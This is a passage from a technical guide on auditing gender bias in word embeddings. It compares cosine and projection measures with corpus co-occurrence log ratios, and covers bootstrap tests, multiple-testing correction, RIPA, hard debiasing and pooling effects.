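The 95% confidence interval for the logarithm of the ratio is 0.59 ± 1.96 × 0.122, or 0.35 to 0.83. The corresponding interval for the ratio itself is about 1.4 to 2.3. This interval is entirely above 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation if the occurrences are independent.

The standard error depends mostly on how often the word occurs near each group's words, and hardly at all on the two large counts. If the word appears there only a dozen times, the standard error is large even in a billion-word corpus. If the word never appears near one group's words, the logarithm is undefined, so the researchers add a small number to every count.

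The result is easy to put in plain language, unlike a difference between two cosines. For "nurse" in Wikipedia, *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* gives a bias of 1.3172. Raising e to that power gives 3.73, which is where the 273% mentioned earlier comes from.

### When a few documents supply most of the count

The formula treats each occurrence of a word as independent evidence, but in real text occurrences cluster. An author who has used a word once is likely to use it again, and a biography of one nurse may contain the word "nurse" a hundred times.

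The name "Matilda" is an extreme case. In the fiction that Lijffijt and colleagues studied, men used it 408 times (56.7 per million words) and women 169 times (20.2 per million). The formula above gives an interval of about 2.3 to 3.4 for the ratio of these rates, and a chi-squared test, which also assumes independent words, gave a p-value below 0.0001. But the name appears in only five of the 409 texts. One book by a man contains all 408 uses by men, and one by a woman contains 155 of the 169 uses by women. A bootstrap test, which resamples whole texts, gave a p-value of 0.78, so the counts are not evidence of a difference between male and female novelists in general.

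A stricter threshold would not solve the problem because the error differs from word to word, as Mildenberger (2023) points out in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*. Two words can have the same score even if one is spread evenly over the corpus and the other comes from a handful of documents. Mildenberger therefore treats a corpus as a sample of documents. To compare texts by two groups of authors, the method counts how often the word occurs in each document and records the document's length. It then repeatedly shuffles the group labels among the documents and recalculates the score. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a score at least as extreme as the observed one.

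Shuffling is only valid if the two sets of documents are comparable in type and length. In Mildenberger's examples, poetry by men and poetry by women would qualify, but poems and short stories would not, and neither would two mixtures of tweets, forum posts and news articles.

Counts near "she" and "he" need a slightly different procedure, because one document often contains both and so has no single label to shuffle. The auditor can resample documents instead:

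1. For each document, record how often the word occurs near female words and how many tokens there are near female words, then do the same for male words.
2. Draw documents at random until the sample has as many as the original corpus. Return each document after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Add up the four numbers over the sample and calculate the log ratio.
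4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the new confidence interval.

Suppose that, in the worked example, 40 of the 120 occurrences near female words come from one biography and the rest are in separate documents. About 37% of the samples will omit the biography and have a ratio of around 1.2. About 26% will include it at least twice, which raises the ratio to 2.4 or more. The interval widens from 1.4–2.3 to roughly 1.0–3.3. The best estimate is still 1.8, but the auditor can no longer be confident that the word leans female in this kind of text generally.

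Resampling sentences doesn't have the same effect, because the sentences of the biography would enter the samples separately. The unit should be a whole work, such as an article or a book. If a few authors wrote many of the documents, it may be better to resample authors.

Lijffijt and colleagues recommend the bootstrap or one of two simpler tests, Welch's t-test and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. These tests compare two sets of texts using a word's frequency in each text. *Bootstrap Test*, a free program for R and Matlab, takes these frequencies as input. With the 9,999 samples its documentation suggests, the smallest p-value it can return is 0.0001.

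### Testing a whole list of words

An audit usually covers hundreds of words. If 500 words were all neutral, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 25 of them. Valentini and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the words flagged. For m words, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. The last p-value at or below its threshold marks the cut-off, and every word up to that point counts as skewed.

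For five words with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three words pass, and the fourth fails, though it would have passed an uncorrected test.

The auditor should filter words by significance and then rank them by effect size, as Mildenberger recommends. A very frequent word can have a tiny p-value even if its ratio is only 1.05, while a rare word can reach a ratio of 10 by chance. A word that fails the filter is not necessarily neutral, since it may be too rare to test. To call its usage neutral, the auditor needs an interval that fits inside a margin chosen in advance.

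P-values for cosine measures usually come from shuffling the female and male words between the two lists and recalculating the difference in cosines. They show how much the result depends on the choice of words such as "she" and "daughter", not on the sample of text. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* compared the two approaches on a list of androgynous names in Wikipedia. Only one name was significant at the 10% level with skip-gram cosines, while most were significant with the log ratio. This doesn't show that counting is more sensitive in general, because the cosine test had only eight words on each side to shuffle, and the test for the log ratio treated occurrences as independent, so its p-values are probably too small.

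### Do counts agree with outside records as well as vectors do?

If the simple ratio missed most of what embeddings detect, its clarity would be of little use. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* compared it with cosine measures from GloVe and skip-gram on two corpora: the 2014 English Wikipedia, with 1.2 billion tokens, and English film and television subtitles, with 2.4 billion. There were three sets of outside data. One was the percentage of women in various American occupations, another the percentage of women among Americans with certain androgynous names, and the third a set of human ratings of how feminine or masculine words are. The correlations were:

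| corpus | outside data | PMI | GloVe | skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtitles | occupations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| subtitles | names | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| subtitles | human ratings | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Wikipedia | occupations | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia | names | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | human ratings | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

No measure was consistently best. The ranking also changed when the researchers gave more weight to words with precise estimates. In Wikipedia, PMI's correlation with the human ratings then fell to 0.44 and skip-gram's rose to 0.66. For occupations, PMI moved slightly ahead, with 0.79 against 0.78.

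An auditor therefore loses little by counting, at least with corpora of this size. But two measures can have similar correlations across a list and still disagree on individual words, as the reversal for "evil" in the subtitles shows. Cosines can also change with word frequency, regardless of the words' gender associations.

### Smoothed co-occurrence

In the revised version of *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) used trained vectors to estimate how strongly two words occur together directly, a compromise between raw counts and cosines. For skip-gram, they calculated σ(c · w), the model's estimate of the probability that a pair is real, for an occupation and each of 28 female words, then averaged the results and subtracted the average for 28 male words. This smoothed estimate is never exactly zero, as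 a raw count can be, and it relates "nurse" to "she" directly, whereas their cosine depends on shared neighbours such as "matron".

They tested the measure on the 2017 English Wikipedia against the share of women in two lists of American occupations. The rank correlations were:

| measure | 40 occupations | 96 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| positive PMI, direct co-occurrence | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| skip-gram, average cosine | 0.55 | 0.59 |
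| skip-gram, smoothed co-occurrence | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GloVe, average cosine | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| GloVe, smoothed co-occurrence | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Direct co-occurrence correlated more strongly with employment than cosines did in each family of vectors, except for GloVe on the shorter list. The margins are modest, and with 40 occupations, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.4 to 0.8. A closer match with employment doesn't prove that a measure describes the text better, since the text need not match employment.

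With both approaches, more of the 496 occupations leaned male than female. But smoothed co-occurrence gave a stronger female lean to a few neutral occupations, notably "nurse" and "housekeeper". It also responded faster when Rekabsaz and colleagues made the corpus more balanced by adding copies of its sentences with the gendered words swapped, which helps a team check whether a change to its training text has worked.

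Smoothed co-occurrence needs the neighbour vectors, which many published embeddings leave out. It also comes from the same training run as the vectors being audited, so unlike a count, it is not an independent check. It also has no simple confidence interval. It is useful for words that are too rare to count, as a supplement to counts for the rest.

Sometimes an auditor wants to measure indirect associations. Rekabsaz and colleagues give the example of the stereotype that links girls with pink. Much of that association may be indirect, through words for clothes, and a count of "pink" near "girl" would miss that part. They note that cosines are not ideal here either, because they also include irrelevant shared neighbours.

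### Counts and embeddings in 1,255 textbooks

For *Sexist textbooks*, Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd (2024) collected 1,255 English-language school textbooks from 34 countries, totaling 37.2 million words, and used both approaches on them. They counted 178,142 male words and 82,113 female ones, using lists of 68 male and 68 female nouns and pronouns.

The occupation counts included only sentences that contained a job title and words for just one gender. Of the 20 occupations that the books mention most, only "nurse" and "domestic help" occurred more often with female words than with male ones. In South Asian books, 14 of the 15 most common occupations occurred more often with male words. In books from Australia, Britain and the United States, six of the 15 occurred more often with female words or about equally with both.

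These shares use raw counts, so they reflect both how often the books mention each gender and any association between particular jobs and one gender. The books mention men more than twice as often as women, with female words making up about 32% of all gendered words. If 40% of an occupation's sentences are female, the occupation looks male by raw count, but its female-to-male ratio is about 1.4 times the ratio in the books overall, so it leans female relative to that baseline. This adjusted ratio is more suitable for comparison with a word's vector, while raw shares are closer to what a pupil sees on the page.

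To study themes, Crawfurd and colleagues trained word2vec on the whole corpus and compared each word's cosine similarity to male and female words. Words about work and achievement were generally closer to male words, most strongly "leader", "authority" and "powerful". Every word about appearance or the home was closer to female words. To estimate uncertainty, they trained 50 new models on resampled sentences. Since sentences from the same book resemble each other, resampling whole books would probably have given wider intervals.

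The researchers followed advice to train embeddings on at least 1.5 million tokens, but only ten of the 34 countries had that many. They could still count gendered words in every book.

### Rare words and missing synonyms

If the word in the worked example had occurred 12 and 15 times instead of 120 and 150, with a tenth as many tokens near each group's words, the ratio would still be 1.8, but the interval would run from about 0.8 to 3.8. The auditor could not tell which group the word is skewed toward. Detecting a small skew takes many more occurrences. For an observed ratio of 1.2 to be significant, the word must occur about 230 times near each group's words, and more if the occurrences cluster.

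*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* uses "nurture" and "nourish" to illustrate the problem. In Wikipedia, the log ratio was significant for "nurture" but not for "nourish", a rarer word with a similar meaning. That result alone doesn't show whether "nourish" is neutral or there is too little data. The smoothing in an embedding helps in such cases.

The paper's remedy is to count synonyms and other forms of a word together. This works if writers use them in the same way, but the pooled count describes the whole group, and the audit may concern the vector of only one word. It is safer to report the single word's figure first, with its wide interval, and the pooled figure beside it.

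The lists for each group can have gaps too. A list without names misses mentions of people by name. When Crawfurd and colleagues added names to their totals, the female share rose from 32% to 36%. But software that finds names makes mistakes, and its accuracy differs between the groups. In a check of five books, 78% of the words it identified as male names were really names, compared with 65% for female names. The researchers therefore left names out of their main figures for representation.

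### Mentions that do not describe

A count of how often "doctor" appears near "he" includes sentences in which "he" is not the doctor. Crawfurd and colleagues give the example "he went to the doctor", which their method counts as a male doctor. Such errors would mostly blur the result if they were equally common for both genders, but they may not be. In a text about maternity care, "she" will often occur near "doctor" because the patients are women, and the count will make the doctors look female.

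Narrower windows help a little. Parsing, in which software works out the grammar of each sentence, can help more. Crawfurd and colleagues used it to find the adjectives and verbs linked to gendered words. "Married", "beautiful" and "quiet" mostly described female characters, and "powerful", "rich" and "wise" mostly male ones. But parsing leaves fewer examples and adds its own errors. With either method, an auditor should read a random sample of the sentences behind each important ratio, perhaps 50 from each side, and record how many describe a member of the group.

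### What a comparison of two groups leaves out

The log ratio compares only women and men, so it leaves out people who are neither. A text that never mentions them can get the same score as one that mentions them constantly. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* acknowledges that it treats gender as binary. Crawfurd and colleagues acknowledge the same and add that their textbooks contain only male and female characters, which is also a finding about the books.

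Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, takes the criticism further by drawing on queer studies, a field that examines how societies define gender and sexuality. Calado argues that the problem is binary thinking itself, not only the choice of two genders. The paper criticizes the idea that bias is a single quality that a text either has or lacks, because this merges stereotypes, insulting language and underrepresentation, which have different effects and may need different remedies. It also criticizes the idea that gendered words come in symmetrical pairs, so that treating the two words equally means treating the two groups equally. For example, "spinster" is an insult, while "bachelor" is not and also names a university degree.

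The criticism is conceptual and includes no new experiment. Part of it is overstated, because WEAT and the log ratio both give degrees of association, not a yes or a no. Calado also does not explicitly discuss nonbinary identities. But the point about merging different kinds of bias applies directly to the log ratio. Dividing by the number of tokens near each group's words makes the comparison of rates fair, but also removes underrepresentation from the result. A textbook could mention ten times as many men as women and still have a ratio of exactly 1 for every occupation. The ratio also cannot distinguish a neutral description from an insult.

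An auditor can address much of this by reporting more than one number. The totals for each group show underrepresentation, the ratios show which words go with which group, and reading sampled sentences can reveal insults. With more than two groups, the auditor can compare a word's rate near each group's words with its rate in the rest of the corpus, so that no group has to be treated as another's opposite. This comparison is harder for nonbinary people in English, because "they" usually refers to several people and a simple count cannot separate that use from references to one nonbinary person. If there is too little data for a ratio, the auditor should report the raw count, even if it is zero.

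## Why a word can be neutral in the vectors and skewed in the text

An auditor will find some words with a projection near zero but a log ratio well away from zero. Someone may have edited the vectors, or the edit may have relied on word pairs that don't cover the skew. Training may also have distorted the association, or opposite associations may have cancelled out. These causes call for different responses, so the auditor has to work out which apply to each word.

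### A zero that the edit guarantees

For any vector w and a bias direction b of length 1, the dot product of the hard-debiased vector with b is

(w − (w · b) b) · b = w · b − (w · b)(b · b) = 0

because b · b = 1. The result is zero whatever w is. It would be zero if the corpus used "nurse" evenly, if every nurse in the corpus were a woman, or if w were a list of random numbers. Since every possible corpus leads to the same zero, the zero is no evidence about how this corpus uses the word. The debiasing theorem doesn't change that, because the unbiased corpus it refers to is hypothetical.

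The same point affects how to interpret an experiment by Kresin and colleagues, who fitted principal components to gender pairs and removed them cumulatively in one test and one at a time in another. Removing the first component brought the average projection of neutral words close to zero, while removing any other single component hardly changed it. They concluded that direct bias is concentrated in the first component. But if the gender direction used for the measurement was close to the first component, both results follow largely from the geometry, because principal components are at right angles to each other and removing one cannot change a projection on another.

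Their WEAT results are more informative because WEAT does not use that direction. As they removed components, the WEAT score fell more slowly and sometimes rose again, and no single removal changed it much.

An edit to the vectors is usually easy to detect. In unedited vectors, the projections of occupation words onto the gender direction are spread on both sides of zero. After hard debiasing, thousands of words have a projection of zero to several decimal places, and only the words exempted as gender-specific still vary. An auditor with an undocumented file can fit a direction to the usual ten gendered word pairs and plot the projections along it. A tall spike at or very near zero suggests that someone has edited the file. If the unedited vectors are also available, the auditor can compare the two files word by word. Both come from the same text, so any change in projection comes from the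 edit.

### Even towards one pair, uneven towards another

A projection of zero also applies only to the word pairs behind the direction. As Ethayarajh and colleagues warned with their policeman/policewoman example, a vector that is neutral towards man/woman may not be neutral towards other pairs. The same can happen in the text itself. Suppose an auditor finds these invented counts for "patrol":

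| near the word | tokens | "patrol" | rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| woman | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| policeman | 400,000 | 1,200 | 3.0 |
| policewoman | 40,000 | 40 | 1.0 |

"Patrol" appears with "man" and "woman" at the same rate, but its rate with "policeman" is three times its rate with "policewoman". Pooling the four words into one male and one female list gives a ratio of only 1.19, because "man" and "woman" supply most of the tokens. A system that handles police reports would mostly process the skewed usage.

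One direction can represent many gender pairs well only if the pairs differ in similar ways. If every pair differed by the same vector, so that "he" minus "she" equaled "father" minus "mother", a single component would account for all of the variation. Kresin and colleagues found that the first component held about 48% of the variance between gender pairs, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten more than 93%. Some of the remainder is probably noise from the other meanings of individual words. Still, about half of the difference between the male and female words lies outside the direction that hard debiasing normally removes.

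Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the choice of word pair matters little for a projection, and that replacing man/woman with king/queen would have a negligible effect. Their argument requires the pairs to have roughly the same difference vector, which may not be true of policeman/policewoman. An auditor should therefore test whether the pairs that matter for the application meet this requirement.

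Names are worth testing separately because the usual ten pairs include only one pair of names, Mary/John. One of Apsel and Jones's ten tests compared how men's and women's names were associated with words about careers and family. When they counted direct co-occurrence, men's names were equally associated with both topics, while women's names were more strongly associated with family than with careers. Women's names were also less strongly associated with careers than men's names were. Equalising "he" and "she" may not remove this difference.

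Some researchers no longer rely on pronouns and gendered nouns. Cafferata, in *Name-Based Embedding Debiasing*, presents a method that captures several demographic dimensions at once, including gender, race and age, without a specific demographic vocabulary. A direction based on names may remove associations that a pronoun direction misses, but a score of zero would still mean only that a word is neutral relative to the names used to define that direction.

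To check whether the word lists are too narrow, the auditor should calculate the projection and the counts separately for each pair, including some pairs that the debiasing method did not use. The lists are too narrow if the values are near zero for the original pairs and clearly different from zero for the others. An average over all the pairs can hide this difference.

### A measure that puts vectors and counts on one scale

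Vectors can also differ from the text when nobody has edited them, because training compresses the co-occurrence table. To see how much this affects a particular word, an auditor needs to measure its association in the corpus and in the vectors in the same units.

Ethayarajh and colleagues devised the relational inner product association (RIPA) for this purpose. For a word w and a pair such as x = "man" and y = "woman", it is

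RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

RIPA is the signed length of w's projection onto the line between the two words' vectors. A positive value here means a male lean, whereas a positive log ratio in the previous section meant a female lean. Unlike a cosine, RIPA doesn't normalize the length of w. With several word pairs, the line's direction is the first principal component of the differences between the paired vectors.

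For skip-gram vectors, RIPA has a direct link to counts under the debiasing theorem's assumptions of perfect reproduction and neighbour vectors that are λ times the target vectors. The derivation has four steps:

1. The dot product of w with the neighbour vector of x is PMI(w, x) − log k, where k is the number of false partners drawn for each real pair in training. The same holds for y.
2. Subtracting one from the other removes log k and leaves PMI(w, x) − PMI(w, y), which equals log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)].
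3. Because the neighbour vectors are λ times the target vectors, w · (x − y) is this logarithm divided by λ.
4. Under the same assumptions, the length |x − y| depends only on constants of the model and on how often x and y occur together.

Putting the steps together gives

RIPA(w) = K × log [ p(w | x) / p(w | y) ]

K = 1 / √( λ (α − csPMI(x, y)) )

Here csPMI(x, y) is PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), and α is a constant that depends on the model. K is the same for every word w. So if the assumptions held, a word's RIPA towards man/woman would be zero exactly when the word occurred at the same rate near "man" as near "woman".

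Suppose λ is 1, α is −1 and csPMI for the pair is −10. Then K is 1/√9, or 1/3. A word that is twice as likely to occur near "man" as near "woman" has a log ratio of 0.69, so its RIPA should be 0.23. If the trained vector has a RIPA of 0.05 instead, training has left most of the association out of the vector.

GloVe's RIPA is harder to interpret because its formula also contains the two learned terms that account for how common x and y are. If those terms equal the logarithms of the two words' counts, it means the same as skip-gram's. Other researchers have conjectured that the terms do equal these logarithms in practice, but an auditor who uses GloVe can't assume this.

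### Which words training changed

Ethayarajh and colleagues used this link to compare a corpus with the vectors trained on it. They trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and did not debias the vectors. For each word, they calculated the RIPA implied by the co-occurrence counts and the RIPA of the trained vector, averaging each over the ten usual gender pairs.

They used 432 words in three groups. One had 164 words that are gendered by definition, from analogies such as king/queen, and another had 68 stereotyped words, from analogies such as doctor/nurse. The remaining 200 were neutral words, drawn at random from those that occurred at least 10,000 times and did not belong to either of the other groups. Their examples include:

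| word | group | in the corpus | in the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ballpark | neutral | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| speed | neutral | 0.036 | −0.005 |
| hormonal | neutral | −0.326 | −0.551 |
| doctor | stereotyped | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | stereotyped | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| housekeeper | stereotyped | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| nurse | stereotyped | −0.190 | −1.047 |

"Ballpark" leans clearly male in the text, about twice as far as the average neutral word, but only slightly male in the vectors. "Architect" leans slightly female in the text but male in the vectors. "Doctor" and "housekeeper" lean female by almost the same amount in the text, but in the vectors the lean of "housekeeper" is more than 15 times as large.

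Suppose an auditor accepts any value between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. "Ballpark", "speed" and "doctor" would be neutral in the vectors, but only "speed" and "architect" would be neutral in the corpus. An audit of the vectors alone would miss the skew of "ballpark" and "doctor", and would flag "architect" even though its usage is neutral.

These words are illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are. The group averages, which ignore the direction of the lean, are a better guide to what training usually does:

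| group | words | in the corpus | in the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| stereotyped | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| gendered by definition | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |

For neutral words, the average change was −0.006, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.84). Skip-gram evidently doesn't tend to hide skew in neutral words, and it strengthened the association for stereotyped words. Unedited vectors therefore miss skew only in individual words such as "ballpark". An auditor can't work out from the averages how many such words there are, because a word whose lean grew offsets one whose lean shrank.

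The corpus figures also depend on two constants that the researchers estimated. They set λ to 1, based on earlier work, and α to −1, the value that best fitted the lengths |x − y|. If α is wrong, the corpus figures are all too large or too small by a similar proportion, so the near-equality of 0.125 and 0.119 is somewhat uncertain. The average lean in the vectors was 0.95 times the corpus figure for neutral words and 1.8 times for stereotyped ones. That difference is more certain, because an error in scale would affect both groups about equally. Such an error is also unlikely to have reversed the sign for "architect".

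If a team later debiases vectors like these, the auditor can record each word's value in the corpus, in the unedited vectors and in the edited vectors. For "nurse", these values would be −0.190, −1.047 and 0. Training strengthened the association, and the edit would remove it. For "ballpark", they would be 0.254, 0.050 and 0, so about 80% of the gap between the corpus and the edited vectors would have existed before the edit.

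### Separating noise from a consistent distortion

Ethayarajh and colleagues cite earlier experiments showing that the error in reconstructing the table for pairs of words is centred on zero and tends to be smaller for pairs that often occur together. This noise should therefore be worst for words that rarely occur near "she", "he" and the other seed words, even if those words are common overall.

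The auditor can train the vectors several times with different random starting values. If the RIPA of "ballpark" varies widely from run to run, the gap is probably noise, and an average over the runs will be more reliable than any single file. If it is about 0.05 every time, compared with 0.254 in the corpus, the gap has a more systematic cause. The auditor can also train longer vectors. These can usually reproduce the table more closely, so a gap caused by compression should shrink as the vectors get longer.

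RIPA has no p-value. The vectors don't record how many co-occurrences produced an association, so a confidence interval has to come from the corpus counts. If the interval for a word's log ratio is wide, the log ratio may be noisier than the RIPA score, and a difference between the two is weak evidence that training went wrong.

### Shared neighbours that pull the other way

Sometimes the distortion is systematic because the vectors also reflect second-order association, which comes from the neighbours that words share. This can strengthen a direct association, which is how Ethayarajh and colleagues explain why stereotyped words became more gendered in their vectors. For other words, the shared neighbours lean the opposite way from the direct association, and the two partly or fully cancel out.

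The clearest published case is the word "evil" in the film and television subtitles. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* found that it leaned male by PMI and female by skip-gram cosines. Both measures used the same text and the same ten-word window, so a difference in the data can't explain the reversal.

The subtitles average between five and six words per sentence, and the researchers treated each sentence as a separate document. The PMI figure therefore reflects cases where "evil" and a gendered word appear in the same sentence. The skip-gram figure also reflects the other words that appear near both "evil" and the gendered words across the corpus.

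The paper does not identify which shared neighbours produced the female lean, noting that the source is hard to trace exactly. One guess is that "evil" appears alongside words for female villains, such as "witch" and "stepmother". Word frequency may also have contributed, since Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2025) report that changing word frequencies can reverse the sign of an embedding measure of gender bias.

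A small invented table shows how a reversal can arise. The entries are positive PMI values, and there are only four context words:

| | he | she | witch | army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| she | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| cruel | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

"Cruel" has a PMI of 2 with "he" and 1 with "she". Since the logarithm is base 2, "cruel" is twice as likely to occur near "he" as near "she". But its cosine is 7/(3 × 3.5), or 0.67, with "he" and 9/(3 × 3.5), or 0.86, with "she". The vector for "cruel" is closer to the one for "she" because both words often occur near "witch".

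If the value for "cruel" and "witch" were 1.5 instead of 2.5, both cosines would be 0.81. The word would then look neutral in the vectors, even though it would still be twice as likely to occur near "he". The same result would appear every time the auditor retrained the model on the same text, so it would not be noise.

Apsel and Jones provide some evidence on how often the two kinds of association diverge. Their three gender tests compared careers with family, maths with the arts, and science with the arts. All three were significant in direct co-occurrence, but only the first had a strong effect in shared neighbours. The mental-illness test was significant only in shared neighbours. Words for mental and for physical illness both occurred directly with words for "permanent" more than with words for "temporary", so the direct counts showed no significant contrast. These tests cover whole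 lists of words, so they provide little evidence of how often a single word reverses as "evil" did.

### Tracing a lean to its context words

Rekabsaz and colleagues developed a way to find the neighbours responsible. It requires vectors in which each number belongs to a known context word, such as rows of PMI values. Ordinary word2vec vectors don't have this property, but an auditor can rebuild such a row by combining a word's target vector with the neighbour vectors of all the other words. Let F be the average row of the female words and M the average row of the male words. The contribution of context word c to the lean of w is

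contribution(c) = (w_c / |w|) × (F_c / |F| − M_c / |M|)

The contributions add up to the difference between the two cosines. For "cruel", the contributions before dividing by the lengths are −2 from "he", +1 from "she", +5 from "witch" and −2 from "army". They total +2, and the female lean comes from "witch".

In Wikipedia, the context words that moved "physician" most towards the female side were "midwife", "nurse", "suffragist", "nursing" and "nurses". The top five on the male side included "apprenticed" and "grandfather". "Enlisted", "surgeon" and "sergeant" moved "nurse", which leans female overall, towards the male side. Rekabsaz and colleagues treat influences like these as errors in measuring gender. This is reasonable if the question is whether the text describes physicians as women or men, because "midwife" has little bearing on that beyond tending to occur near words about women.

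An auditor who suspects this cause should sort the contributions by size. If "she", "her" and "woman" dominate, the lean is mostly direct and should resemble the count. If words such as "witch" or "sergeant" dominate, the projection reflects an indirect association through the words that appear near the target word. In that case, the auditor should use the log ratio for statements about direct usage and report the indirect association separately.

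### Opposite skews that cancel

In all the cases so far, counts would reveal what the vectors hide. Pooling text from different sources can defeat both measures. Suppose an auditor counts "model" in fashion magazines and engineering journals, and each source has equally many tokens near female and male words:

| source | near female words | near male words | ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| fashion magazines | 80 | 20 | 4 |
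| engineering journals | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| both together | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The word is strongly skewed in each source but neutral in the total. Vectors trained on the combined text would learn from equal counts, so even a perfect reconstruction would have a projection of zero for a pair with this pattern. The pooled count also hides the skew.

More data from the same two sources would not reveal the skew. It would only narrow the 95% interval for the pooled ratio, from 0.76 to 1.32 with 200 occurrences to 0.97 to 1.03 with 20,000. The auditor would then have what looks like firm evidence of neutral usage, even though the word is skewed in both sources.

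The example also involves two senses of "model". A static embedding gives both senses a single vector, so a female lean in one can offset a male lean in the other. Leans can also offset each other across topics and time periods. A word may lean male in a newspaper's sports reports and female in its health reports, or its lean may change over several decades.

Pooling sources can also create a skew. Suppose one source has 900,000 tokens near male words and 100,000 near female words, and a certain word makes up 10 of every 10,000 tokens near both. A second source has the opposite proportions, and the word makes up 1 of every 10,000 tokens near both. The word is neutral in each source, but in the combined text it occurs 910 times in a million tokens near male words and 190 times in a million near female words, a ratio of 4.8. Dividing by the number of tokens near each group's words corrects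 for unequal mentions within one kind of text, but not for a mixture like this one.

The auditor therefore needs to stratify both measures, calculating them separately for each source, topic, period or sense. For the counts, the auditor then tests whether the log ratio differs between strata. In the "model" example, the log ratios are 1.39 and −1.39, each with a standard error of 0.25. They differ by 2.77, with a standard error of 0.35. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of nearly eight standard errors if the occurrences are independent. If the occurrences cluster in a few documents, the auditor should get the standard errors by resampling documents within each source.

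The auditor can train a separate embedding for each source that has enough text. Separately trained embeddings don't share coordinates, so the auditor needs to find a bias direction for each one and can compare only the projections. Senses are harder to separate than sources. With newer models, the auditor can group the vectors of individual occurrences by sense. With static vectors, it may be enough to label a few hundred sentences by hand and count within each sense.

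It is best to choose the strata before looking at the results, because anyone who keeps dividing a corpus will eventually find a subset in which a word is skewed by chance. More strata also mean more tests, and the correction for multiple tests has to include every test.

Pooling over words causes a similar problem. Apsel and Jones point out that WEAT reduces the associations among four sets of words to a single value. When they separated the parts of the maths and arts test, neither the maths words nor the arts words differed significantly in their association with men and women. Both genders were more strongly associated with the arts words than with the maths words. The two small gender differences were significant only when combined. A combined score can also be near zero because the differences have opposite signs.

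Ethayarajh and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using absolute values in their group averages, so that a male-leaning word could not offset a female-leaning one. But they took the absolute value only after averaging over the ten pairs, so a word that leaned male on he/she and female on father/mother could still average out to neutral.

### Did anyone promise to describe the text?

A developer could object that none of this counts against debiasing. The edit is meant to stop a system from reproducing an association in its training text, and Bolukbasi and colleagues did not offer the edited vectors as a record of how people write. If "nurse" leans female in Wikipedia and its edited vector still does too, the edit has failed.

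This reply is correct when the claim is about the edited vectors, the system uses those vectors rather than the words themselves, and the developer is entitled to remove the association. The claim "In this file, 'nurse' is equally distant from 'he' and 'she'" is true whatever the corpus contains, so a log ratio of 1.3 does not contradict it.

The reply fails when the sentence is about language or data. "Our training text treats occupations neutrally" is a claim about the text, which editing vectors doesn't change. "'Nurse' is now a gender-neutral word" could refer to the word's definition, which was already neutral, or to its usage, which the count shows is not. The developer can always say they meant only the distances between vectors, but that may not answer the question a client or regulator asked. For example, distances between edited vectors don't show whether a set of job adverts describes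 women and men evenly.

Researchers who use embeddings to study text also can't give this reply, because the whole purpose of their work is to describe the text. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* cites several studies that use ready-made vectors to assess bias in the corpora they were trained on. These vectors are normally unedited, so they don't have the zero that an edit guarantees, but compression, shared neighbours and pooling can all still mislead.

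A mixed case arises when a team uses unedited vectors to decide which words need attention. Even if the team never claims that the vectors describe the text, it assumes they do whenever it drops a word for having a small projection. It would probably drop "ballpark", whose projection is 0.050, and nobody would then look at the sentences in which the word leans male. The developer's reply doesn't apply to this use, because the team made the decision before any debiasing.

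## Errors that come from the embedding measure itself

A cosine or a projection can also disagree with the counts because it depends on more than association, such as how common a word is or which seed words stand for each group. These errors can create a lean toward one group that the text doesn't contain, or hide one that it does. An auditor has to rule them out before attributing the disagreement to the word or the text.

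### Frequent words lean towards the more frequent group

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) scored whole vocabularies for gender. Each word's score was its average cosine with eight female words minus its average cosine with eight male words. In ready-made GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words leaned male on average, and less frequent words leaned female. In word2vec's Google News vectors, the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly male.

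To test whether common words really occur in more male contexts, the researchers trained skip-gram and GloVe on the 2021 English Wikipedia, and then on five copies of it with all the words in random order. Shuffling leaves each word as frequent as before but makes its neighbours random, so no word has a real association with either gender. In the shuffled copies, words still leaned further towards male as they became more frequent with both methods, and the effect was large from about 10,000 occurrences upwards. Rare words leaned female with GloVe and slightly male with skip-gram. The log ratio of counts had no clear trend, only a slight male lean at all frequencies.

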